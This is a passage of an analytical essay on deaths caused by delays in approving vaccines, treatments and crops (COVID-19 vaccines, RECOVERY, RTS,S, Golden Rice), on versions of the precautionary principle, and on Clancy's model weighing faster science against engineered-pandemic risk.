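Ioannidis and colleagues also estimate that vaccination saved 14.8 million life-years, or about six per death averted. A vaccine that prevents a small child's death saves around ten times as many life-years.

The largest delay may have been in distribution. Watson and colleagues calculate that another 599,300 people would have lived if every country had fully vaccinated 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted. Ninety-six countries and territories fell short because of limited supply, weak delivery systems and reluctance to be vaccinated. Even an eighth of those lives, about 75,000, would far exceed Kadelka's estimate for the FDA's rule.

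Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccines at Velocity*, adapted Watson's model to estimate how many deaths earlier vaccination would have averted in the United States and Britain. They work for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for faster vaccine trials. Starting 30 days earlier would have averted 53,000 deaths in the United States by July 2021, and starting 90 days earlier 130,000. For Britain the figures are 10,000 and 48,000. By January 2022 the American gain from starting 90 days earlier shrinks to 65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lose their protection earlier, and some who survived the first winter die in the next wave. The model also assumes that factories had been stockpiling doses since the summer, which is hard to reconcile with Pfizer's production problems.

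### Mulligan's trillion dollars

Mulligan estimates the cost of a six-month delay to COVID-19 vaccines in the United States in two ways. The first starts with 500,000 deaths a year, or 250,000 in six months, and assumes the vaccine would have prevented 90 per cent of them, saving 225,000 lives. He values each life at $2.1 million instead of the usual $10 million, because the people who died had about four healthy years left on average, compared with 19 for the general population. This puts the cost of the delay at $470 billion.

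His second method adds what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. If a vaccine would have raised private output by 3 to 10 per cent and cut deaths by a third to two-thirds, a six-month delay costs between $680 billion and $2.05 trillion. Death counts leave out these losses. If people without a vaccine had stayed at home, fewer of them would have died, but they would have missed more work, schooling and medical care.

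Mulligan chose a six-month delay for convenience and invites readers to scale his estimates to other lengths. A three-week delay would cost $54 billion by the first method and $80 billion to $240 billion by the second. These figures assume that a delay in approval postpones every later step equally, which isn't true when manufacturing capacity limits supply. According to Borrell, supply took about four months to catch up with demand, and during that time an earlier approval would have helped only as many people as there were doses in storage. Mulligan also counts the cost of closed schools, although the FDA did not close them and he thinks closing them was a mistake.

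### Buying time with money

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme announced in May 2020, saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies usually take in sequence. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how companies began large trials while early ones were still running. One company said that reviewing its Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3 took three weeks instead of the usual six months. Companies also relied on safety data from older vaccines built the same way, and ran some animal studies alongside human trials instead of before them.

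They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. This did not expose patients to an untested product, but companies normally avoid it because a failed trial would leave them with millions of worthless doses. The government took on much of that financial risk, and by the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

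The companies still tested each vaccine on a small group before giving it to tens of thousands, and both vaccines authorised that December were about 95 per cent effective. But the evidence was thinner than for an ordinary licence, which usually requires six months of follow-up. The trials left out children and pregnant women, and did not establish how well a single dose worked, which mattered while doses were scarce. Britain lengthened the interval between doses from three weeks to 12 so that more people could have a first one, and a study cited by Więcek and colleagues estimates that this averted 10,000 deaths.

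A longer wait would have revealed little about the rarest side effects. A trial that vaccinates 20,000 people will usually miss a reaction that affects one in 100,000, however long the trial runs. Severe allergic reactions followed about 11 of every million Pfizer doses and 2.5 of every million Moderna doses. The vaccines also occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

### RECOVERY

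Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments saved time by giving busy hospitals little extra work. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart-attack treatments including streptokinase. Doctors could enrol almost anyone in hospital with COVID-19, follow-up was light, and several drugs shared one comparison group. RECOVERY took its first patient nine days after its organisers submitted the plan, and enrolled 11,303 in 81 days. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 6,425 of them took part in the comparison of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent of those given the steroid died, compared with 41 per cent of those given usual care.

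Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimate that the RECOVERY trial's result saved 260 lives in British hospitals in the first month. The trial enrolled only about 15 per cent of eligible patients, though the rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent between hospitals. If every hospital had enrolled 50 per cent, they calculate, the result could have come out on 9 April instead of 16 June and saved 2,880 people. The April date is impossible, because the trial counted deaths over 28 days and had enrolled its first patient only three weeks earlier. Early May is more realistic, but the worst of the first wave had passed by then. Faster recruitment would still have saved lives, probably many more than the 260 saved in that first month.

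Meanwhile, the FDA had authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on very little evidence. In the RECOVERY trial, patients given it were, if anything, more likely to die or need a ventilator.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a *challenge trial*, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and deliberately infect them, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. Więcek and colleagues estimate that such a trial takes up to eight weeks once the virus is ready to use. Preparing a safe and consistent supply of virus may take six months, though they suspect that experts base this figure on habit. Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge study, with £33.6 million of government backing. The study began in 2021, after vaccination had started, and its purpose was to find the right dose of virus.

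A challenge trial alone would not have brought authorisation forward. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that Pfizer's ordinary trial measured efficacy in 105 days, and Pfizer then had to wait for safety data. Challenge trials use young volunteers, so they can't show whether a vaccine protects an 85-year-old, and they enrol too few people to detect uncommon side effects. To gain two or three months, companies would also have had to start safety testing in tens of thousands of people in the spring of 2020. Więcek and colleagues think this might have allowed approval in September, but call the timetable very ambitious.

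Challenge trials would be more useful when a disease is too rare or too well controlled for an ordinary trial to finish quickly. They can also be worthwhile even if they seldom succeed. Więcek and colleagues imagine spending $100 million on a method that has a 10 per cent chance of bringing approval forward by one to three months, for vaccines that have a one in three chance of working. The expected gain is 3,300 lives. They put the cost at about $300 a life, but $100 million divided by 3,300 is about $30,000, which is still very cheap by the standards of American medicine.

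### The first malaria vaccine

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children under five. The British company GSK made the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, and its trial of about 15,000 children in seven African countries ended in 2014. Four doses cut malaria cases by 36 per cent over about four years in children who had their first dose between five and 17 months old.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
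|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency's favourable opinion | July 2015 | |
| First child vaccinated in the pilot programmes | April 2019 | 45 |
| WHO recommends wide use | October 2021 | 30 |
| First routine vaccination outside the pilot countries | January 2024 | 27 |

The European regulator judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but the trial had produced some worrying results. Vaccinated children had more meningitis and more cerebral malaria, the form that affects the brain. Vaccinated girls had died at nearly twice the rate of girls in the comparison group, although boys had not. WHO's advisers also doubted that clinics could deliver a fourth dose more than a year after the third. In October 2015 they asked for pilot programmes before any wider use.

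The pilots, in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, had reached more than 800,000 children by October 2021. None of the three safety concerns was confirmed, families kept using bed nets, and hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by about 30 per cent. After four years, researchers found 13 per cent fewer deaths among children old enough for the vaccine in the areas that offered it, a larger effect than people had expected from the original trial.

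International funders paid about $49 million for the first phase of the pilots, but the harm from the delay was probably far greater than that expense. Penny and colleagues (2016) compared four models of malaria and estimated that RTS,S would prevent about 480 deaths for every 100,000 children fully vaccinated. GSK could promise only 18 million doses for the first three years of wider use, enough for 1.5 million children a year. It hoped eventually to make 15 million doses a year, enough for 3.75 million children. By the usual delay-death formula, each year of delay therefore led to between 7,000 and 18,000 deaths. From the European opinion to WHO's recommendation, the total is between about 45,000 and 113,000, minus the few thousand lives saved by the pilots. The lower figure is more plausible, because GSK would also have needed time to expand production if wider use had begun in 2015.

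The pilots were worth running because the deaths among girls might have been a real effect of the vaccine. If the vaccine had killed one in every hundred girls, vaccinating 1.5 million children a year would have killed about 7,500 girls a year, as many children as the vaccine was expected to save. But the 45 months before the first injection resolved none of these questions. Funders had to agree on the money, WHO had to choose countries, and each country had to prepare its clinics and its system for recording deaths. If they had done most of this while the large trial was still running, the pilots could have started perhaps two or three years earlier with the same safeguards. At the lower rate of production, that would have saved about 14,000 to 22,000 children, or around a million life-years.

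### Golden Rice

Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots that the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack the vitamin can go blind and are more likely to die of infections. In 2000 the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had added genes that make rice produce beta-carotene in the grain. No country allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice commercially until 2021.

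In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimate that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed, equivalent to the deaths of more than 20,000 small children. They treat the rice as available from the early 2000s. Taking into account that releasing a crop is hard to undo, they calculate that waiting was worthwhile only if the costs of approval seemed to be at least $199 million a year. They take this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

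Their figure would be a cautious estimate if the crop had been ready. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) estimated that widespread use in India would save between 200,000 and 1.4 million healthy life-years a year. But the rice of 2000 contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. A small child needs about 400 micrograms of vitamin A a day, and in a later test adults made one microgram of the vitamin from every 3.8 micrograms of beta-carotene in Golden Rice. At that rate, the child would have had to eat almost a kilogram of dry rice a day. In 2005 scientists at the company Syngenta produced a version with up to 23 times as much pigment, so a useful crop existed for at most the second half of the decade.

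Breeders then had to cross the new trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The first line they chose yielded poorly in Philippine trials, and its developers replaced it around 2014. Indian scientists bred a closely related line into Swarna, one of India's most popular varieties. They reported in 2017 that the plants were stunted and produced much less grain because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene that affects growth. So for most of Wesseler and Zilberman's decade, Indian regulators had no variety to approve that farmers would have wanted. Activists destroyed a Philippine field trial in 2013, but the poor yields delayed the crop far more.

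Regulation contributed to the breeding problems. Regulators approve each DNA insertion separately, and each approval is expensive, so developers had to commit to one line early. Potrykus complained that the rules also kept the plants in greenhouses for years. With easier field trials, breeders could have grown several lines side by side and discarded the stunted one sooner. This might have saved a few years, but not the whole decade.

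The health benefit is uncertain too. Early trials of vitamin A capsules suggested they cut deaths among young children by almost a quarter, but a trial of about a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a fall of only 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The rice in the Philippines contains much less beta-carotene than the best laboratory plants, and a child eating 150 grams a day might get about a third of the vitamin A they need. That would help where families eat little else, though capsules and fortified foods already provide some of the same benefit.

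Releasing Golden Rice sooner would have carried little risk for the people who ate it, since beta-carotene is common in food and the body makes only as much vitamin A from it as it needs. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States found the rice safe to eat in 2017 and 2018. Opponents worry more about the crop crossing with other rice and about dependence on companies. Nassim Taleb fears that engineered crops could cause ruinous harm that spreads. The more likely failure was that farmers would lose money on a low-yielding variety and refuse to try a better one.

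The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for commercial growing in July 2021, and farmers began planting it on a small scale the next year. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing the precautionary principle and disagreement among scientists. In August it refused to reconsider. Unless the Supreme Court overturns the ruling, commercial planting is forbidden until the government proves the rice is safe and shows that it has met every legal requirement.

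## What does the precautionary principle require, and does it count deaths from waiting?

The Philippine judges who stopped the planting of Golden Rice relied on the precautionary principle, but lawyers and philosophers use that name for rules that can lead to opposite decisions. Some versions only bar a government from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Others require it to ban a product until the maker has shown that it is safe, even if going without it harms people in the meantime.

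### From Rio to Wingspread

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is an often-quoted wording of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can accept this rule and still decide that a particular ban would do more harm than good.

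The Wingspread Statement of 1998 is stricter. It applies even when the harm is not serious or irreversible, does not require precautions to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that how heavy this burden is depends on what the proponent has to show. Nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the idea is to require proof of safety up to some agreed standard. Requiring proof can also produce knowledge, because a company whose product is legal until proven harmful has a reason not to look for harm.

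Sunstein quotes an even stricter version from a classification by Richard Stewart, another legal scholar. It would prohibit any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 are milder. Officials must first evaluate the possible harm scientifically, then keep their measures in proportion to it and examine the benefits and costs of "action or lack of action".

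Other versions of the principle apply only to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first is the right choice because 6 is better than 5, which seems absurdly cautious. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, the threat is realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond the safe minimum. The last condition usually fails in medicine, since a patient with a fatal disease cares a great deal about what a new treatment might gain them.

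| Version | What triggers it | What follows | Do deaths from waiting count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures | They can, as a cost of the measure |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent | Not explicitly, though people must consider "no action" among the alternatives |
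| European Commission, 2000 | Possible harm that a scientific evaluation has identified | Proportionate measures | Yes |
| Stewart's strictest version | Uncertain potential for substantial harm | A ban, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | No |
| Gardiner's maximin | Realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome, with unknown probabilities | The option with the least bad worst case | Yes, if waiting could itself be unacceptable |

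### Risks on both sides

Sunstein accepts the weak versions, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject. He objects to the strong ones because they give no guidance. If a government must prevent every possible risk to health, it must also prevent the risks that its own precautions create, so the principle ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

In 2015 the World Health Organization's advisers had some reason to fear that the first malaria vaccine was killing girls, and a strong precautionary principle would have required them to withhold it. But withholding it put thousands of children a year at risk of dying from malaria, so the same principle would also have required them to use it.

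Sunstein thinks people don't notice this problem because they look at only some of the risks. Losing what they have bothers them more than missing an equally large gain, so they worry about the patient a new drug injures and overlook the patient it would have cured. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, and they judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. He adds that governments are cautious about different things. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. Self-interest sometimes determines which risks get attention, as when European farmers appeal to precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

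One reply is that the principle should apply only when the evidence of danger meets a minimum standard. This rules out far-fetched worries, but the paralysis returns whenever the evidence that a precaution would cause harm also meets the standard, as it did for the malaria vaccine. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests applying the principle to one danger at a time. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation takes a precaution against infection, even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But a hospital deciding how often to prescribe them should take resistance into account.

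### Precaution that does not forbid itself

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, offers a better reply. He agrees with Rio that uncertainty about a serious threat must not be a reason for inaction. A usable rule then has to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. Steel requires the response to be proportionate, which he defines in two parts. *Consistency* means the rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

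Suppose a regulator must withhold any medicine that might shorten some patients' lives. This rule is consistent when applied to a new hay-fever tablet, since hardly anyone will die for lack of it, but it contradicts itself when applied to a new pancreatic cancer drug, because withholding the drug might also shorten patients' lives. Steel's remedy is to demand stronger evidence of harm until the contradiction disappears. For example, the regulator could withhold the cancer drug if a trial had found more deaths among patients who took it. The revised rule would forbid withholding the drug only if another trial had found that it saves lives.

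Deaths from waiting therefore count under Steel's principle when the evidence for them is about as good as the evidence of danger. That would include deaths from delaying a proven vaccine, but not deaths from delaying a cure that nobody has invented. Efficiency also matters, provided that a precaution's harms include the lives lost while it is in force. A warning label may then be better than a ban, and a pilot programme that starts at once may be better than one that takes 45 months to prepare.

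In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Manson objects that Steel never defines a catastrophe. Steel counts climate change as one because it could severely harm many millions of people, but not a carbon tax that would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, and he gives no common measure for comparing the two. Manson also fears that Steel's approach would count the same harm two or three times, because scientists would use cautious methods and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the results. For example, toxicologists commonly divide the dose that seems safe in animals by 100 to set a limit for people. If a regulator didn't realise this and divided by another ten, the limit would be 1,000 times lower than the animal dose.

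Steel's case for leaning towards caution is historical. In many cases, including asbestos, governments ignored early warnings and people suffered for decades. When he examined supposed examples of excessive caution, he found that governments had often imposed no restriction, or only a mild and reversible one, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. He attributes this pattern to politics, because an influential industry gains now while the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away or not yet born. This explanation is convincing for pollution, but in drug approval, although the company still has influence, the official has more to fear from a harmful drug than from a late one. The delay of the malaria vaccine is also a much more serious example of excessive caution than the saccharin label.

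### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a version of the principle that covers few activities but allows no exceptions. It is a rule against *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. A gambler who loses his last coin is ruined because he can't go on playing. For humanity, ruin would mean extinction or the loss of the natural systems that keep people alive.

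Suppose each use of a technology has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. Anyone who finds that risk acceptable for one use has the same reason to accept it for the next.

| Number of uses | Chance that ruin has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Hundreds of successes in a row could mislead people about whether a technology does more good than harm. If each successful use saves 100,000 lives, but each use also has a one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, the average loss is 800,000 lives per use, eight times the gain.

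Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the cost of ruin as infinite, because the loss lasts for ever. No finite benefit can then outweigh any real chance of it. This proves too much, since a risk of one in a trillion becomes just as unacceptable as a risk of one in 10,000. They reply that life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years, so people can treat the risk of ruin from everyday events as zero. But somebody still has to judge whether the risk from a new technology is real, and the infinite cost gives no help with that. With a finite cost, the argument is more useful. Counting only people now alive, a one in a trillion risk amounts to less than a hundredth of a death, while a one in 10,000 risk is worse than a year of malaria. (Anyone who also counts future generations would make both figures much larger.)

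The table also assumes that each use carries the same risk. If people learned enough from each use to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin would not exceed one in 5,000, however often they used the technology.

The ruin argument does not support slow approval of ordinary medicines. Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccines and limited use of antibiotics, because the harm would not spread through the whole system. They respond similarly to the objection that precaution would lead to paralysis, noting that a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause everyone else to be run over. Thalidomide and Vioxx were terrible for the people they injured, but doctors could stop prescribing them. The argument is relevant to things that multiply and travel on their own, such as an engineered virus.

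### Do modified crops carry a risk of ruin?

Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in the same category. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody can separate them afterwards. People also grow and eat them widely. By 2014, almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of American soybeans were modified. Taleb and colleagues argue that a harmful variety from traditional breeding dies out locally before it spreads, whereas an engineered one can cover a continent within a few years. They are less worried about nuclear power, because scientists have studied its dangers thoroughly and an accident stays fairly local.

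They also apply this to Golden Rice. They write that other sources of vitamin A exist and that the harm from an error with the rice could far exceed its benefits. They regard appeals to hunger as a distraction, and compare accepting modified crops to relieve hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

They are right that the safety record of modified crops proves little. Farmers have grown them widely for about 30 years without a global disaster, but that rules out only a very high risk, of around 10 per cent a year or more. Whether the risk is real depends on how a disaster could happen, and their account of that is weak. A crop gene would have to spread through most of the world's food or wild plants and do fatal damage before anyone noticed and planted something else. Most crops survive poorly without farmers, and a gene that weakens a plant tends to disappear from wild populations.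 The stunted version of Golden Rice failed in this way in the breeders' own fields.

Widespread planting of a single variety is a better reason for concern, but it isn't unique to genetic engineering. By 1970, American breeders had used conventional methods to put one trait into most of the country's maize. The trait made the plants vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15 per cent of that year's crop. The damage was serious but nowhere near ruin, because seed companies went back to older types. Modified crops can do harm, for example by encouraging herbicide-resistant weeds, but people can weigh such harm against the benefits crop by crop.

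### Gene drives and moderate precaution

A *gene drive* fits Taleb's description much better than a crop does. It is engineered DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of half. If a drive works perfectly, does mosquitoes no harm and starts on 1 per cent of the chromosomes in a population, it will be on 72 per cent after seven generations and over 99 per cent after nine. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so a release in one country could alter the insects in neighbouring countries without those countries' consent.

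Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If a drive prevented a quarter of malaria deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 150,000 deaths. Altering or even eliminating a mosquito species would probably not endanger humanity, but it might irreversibly harm other species.

In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies recommended against releasing gene drives, given what was then known, and proposed steps for moving research towards possible use. Kaebnick and colleagues (2016), members and staff of that committee, defended this approach in *Science*. They argued that responsible science needs a moderate form of precaution and is compatible with it, according to The Hastings Center's *Literature and Other Resources on Impact Assessment for Synthetic Biology*. An American presidential commission had recommended a similar attitude to synthetic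 biology in 2010, under the name "prudent vigilance". Researchers worried about moving genes between organisms had set an earlier precedent when they halted some of their own experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write safety guidelines, and then carried on, as Big Think recounts.

This kind of precaution is easier to defend than a ban because people learn something while they wait. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall requires a precaution both to protect people and to produce evidence about the threat. The committee's 2016 advice probably led to few deaths or none, since nobody then had a gene drive ready to release against malaria. The advice would become much harder to justify if researchers had answered the main safety questions and the countries concerned still had no way to reach a decision.

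### The proactionary principle

The futurist Max More proposed a rival rule, which grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to improve the human condition. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Decision-makers must count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm, treat natural and man-made risks alike, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. Where a technology has mixed effects, they should prefer compensation and repair to prohibition. They should also set a date to review every decision.

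More complains that supporters of the precautionary principle imagine the worst case for a new technology and assume that doing without it is harmless. He thinks that if people had applied the principle widely in the past, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is fair criticism of Stewart's strictest version, but the Commission and Steel also require proportionate measures, and neither assumes that inaction is harmless. The main remaining disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is poor.

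More's answer has two weaknesses. He would consider restrictions only when a possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, so his rule could allow something with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. He also puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who often lack the evidence. If this applied to medicines, the FDA would have to show that a drug was useless or dangerous before keeping it off the market, although the company controls the drug and would have less reason to test it. A cautious regulator could still count lost opportunities, as More insists, without accepting his burden of proof.

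### Does someone who delays a cure kill?

Andreessen's word "murder" implies that people who delay a cure kill the patients who die before it arrives. A chemist who delays a cure by retiring early, or a charity that does so by declining to pay for a trial, has failed to help, but hardly anyone would accuse either of killing. An official who forbids a company to sell a drug that patients want is more like someone on a riverbank who holds back a swimmer going to rescue a drowning man.

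The philosopher Stephen John has argued that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to do them good. On that view, a death from a bad drug counts for more than a death from the lack of a good one. Accelerationists reply that a legal ban is also an act, which the state enforces with penalties. Steel defends precaution but agrees with them. He argues that regulating is something a government agency does, so the duty not to harm also covers the harm that regulation causes.

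The reply shows that regulators are more than bystanders, but it doesn't show that they are killers. An official often cannot tell whether a drug will save patients or kill them sooner. Most drugs that finish Phase 1 fail in later trials, so an official who holds them all back at that stage blocks many more drugs that would fail than drugs that would save lives. But once a good trial has shown that a drug works, an official who leaves the application on his desk for months is keeping an effective treatment from dying people, and the accusation that he is killing them is much closer to the truth.

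It also matters who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. Suppose a drug saves 100 patients and kills 20. Someone who thinks causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one would still approve the drug, because the 20 deaths would count as 60. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would reject it, because they would count as 200. But if all the patients had the same disease and understood the odds, taking the drug improved each one's chances, and the heavier weighting would deny them a treatment they had reason to want. The heavier weighting is more appropriate when the harm falls on other people. Pregnant women took thalidomide for nausea, and their children bore the injuries. People who live near a gene-drive release may never have agreed to it.

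One traditional view, the *harm principle*, allows a government to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. It would justify controls on a gene drive much more readily than a ban on an experimental drug for a dying adult. Tabarrok goes further in his article for FEE, arguing that the FDA's real service is information, which it can provide without banning anything. It could grade the evidence for each drug and leave the choice to patients and doctors. But a patient can accept a risk only if somebody has measured it, and companies might run fewer trials if they could sell drugs without them. Patients who die waiting for a drug have not agreed to their risk either, so consent is a reason to offer them a place in a trial or early access, as Birx wanted for nursing-home residents.

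Nobody can identify the victims of delay, but that is a poor reason to give their deaths less weight. Some philosophers favour a person who faces almost certain death over a crowd in which each member faces a small risk, because they think it unfair for one person to bear so much of the danger. This could justify extra effort for a patient who is already dying, but it doesn't justify giving more weight to harm from a bad drug than to harm from a late one, since the victims of both are anonymous when the regulator decides. When Kelsey was reading the thalidomide application, nobody could have named a child in the United States whom the drug would injure.

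## Could faster biology cause more deaths than it prevents?

A regulator decides on one product at a time, but anyone who wants to speed up all of biology has to consider everything the research might lead to, including viruses that a small group could design to kill. Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a donor who makes science more productive might do more harm than good. His paper *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) combines the benefits and the danger in a single calculation.

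He calls the danger the *time of perils*. It begins when biology has advanced enough for terrorists or even individuals to make new viruses, which he estimates will happen in about 2038. From then on, everyone's yearly risk of dying is higher by a fixed amount. Faster science would improve health and raise incomes, but it would also bring that date forward.

### What a year's delay is worth

In Clancy's model, delaying the time of perils shortens it, because its end does not depend on its start. If it had to last a set number of years, delay would only move the danger to people who live later. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that something outside ordinary science, such as very advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. Suppose AI makes engineered viruses harmless in 2060. People would live through 22 dangerous years if the perils began in 2038,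 but 21 if they began in 2039. Each year of delay also makes it more likely that the world changes first and nobody goes through the time of perils.

Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. The parent can't prevent them but can hold science back for a year. Without that delay, the child faces one more year of danger, with an added chance *d* of dying, and if the child dies there will be no grandchild either. The year of science therefore costs 2*d* lifetimes. Its benefits go to the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to reach most people. They include incomes that are 0.25 per cent higher, which Clancy values at 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's wellbeing, and a longer life, worth another 0.26 per cent. Costs and benefits are equal when

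*2d = 0.125% + 0.26%*

so the parent should accept the year of science if the added risk is below about 0.2 per cent a year.

The full model covers everyone alive now or later. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, while an engineered virus could spread everywhere within months. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that past trends stop holding, the chance that they still hold after 74 years is 22 per cent, so the benefits get less than a quarter of their full weight. The model is therefore less favourable to faster science than a count of delay deaths would be, since a vaccine that is ready to use can save people at once.

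Even so, the break-even point is high. Leaving extinction aside, faster science is worthwhile unless the perils add more than 0.1545 per cent to everyone's yearly risk of death. In a world of 8 billion people, that is about 12 million deaths a year, on top of the 60 million or so who die now. A pandemic that killed half of humanity every 320 years would have the same average. When Clancy uses a more realistic model of health, in which medical progress gradually slows, the break-even falls to 0.1315 per cent, or 10.5 million deaths. (These figures are from the version of May 2024. A summary that Clancy posted on a forum gives an older range of 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.)

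### The forecasting tournament

To estimate how many people engineered pandemics might kill, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About 170 people took part. Roughly half were *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and the rest were experts, many of them on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or disease.

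Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue, and finally they showed each team the other teams' reasoning. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

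The table gives the median chance that a pathogen kills more than 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years.

| Pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Biosecurity experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

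Clancy converted these forecasts, and others about even deadlier pandemics, into the yearly risk that the time of perils would add. This took a lot of guesswork. For example, he assumed that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 per cent of people would kill 2 per cent on average.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Average deaths per year, among 8 billion people | 168,000 | 3.1 million |
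| Added risk of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |

The experts' forecasts imply roughly 20 times the superforecasters' risk of death and 140 times their risk of extinction. Even so, the experts' figure of 3.1 million deaths a year is only a quarter of the break-even figure. In the more realistic version of the model, the value of science is about 30 per cent lower under the experts' forecasts and almost unchanged under the superforecasters'. If engineered pandemics could kill people but not end civilisation, both groups' forecasts would support faster science.

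### When extinction counts

Extinction would also destroy everything that might have come afterwards. Clancy measures this loss in years of the world's present wellbeing, so a future worth 1,000 years is as good as 8 billion people living for 1,000 years as they do now. The expected loss from starting the time of perils a year early is then roughly

*added yearly chance of extinction × value of the future*

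By the same measure, in the more realistic version, the gain from a year of science is about 11 days of present wellbeing with the superforecasters' figures and 8 days with the experts'. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing, the expected loss with the superforecasters' extinction risk is 14 hours, so faster science is clearly worthwhile. With the experts' risk, the expected loss is 83 days, about ten times the gain.

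Under the experts' forecasts, faster science stops being worthwhile once the future is worth more than 95 years, or 472 years in the simpler version of the model. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the limit is between 19,000 and 91,000 years. Someone who values the future at a few thousand years would therefore slow science down if they believed the experts and speed it up if they believed the superforecasters.

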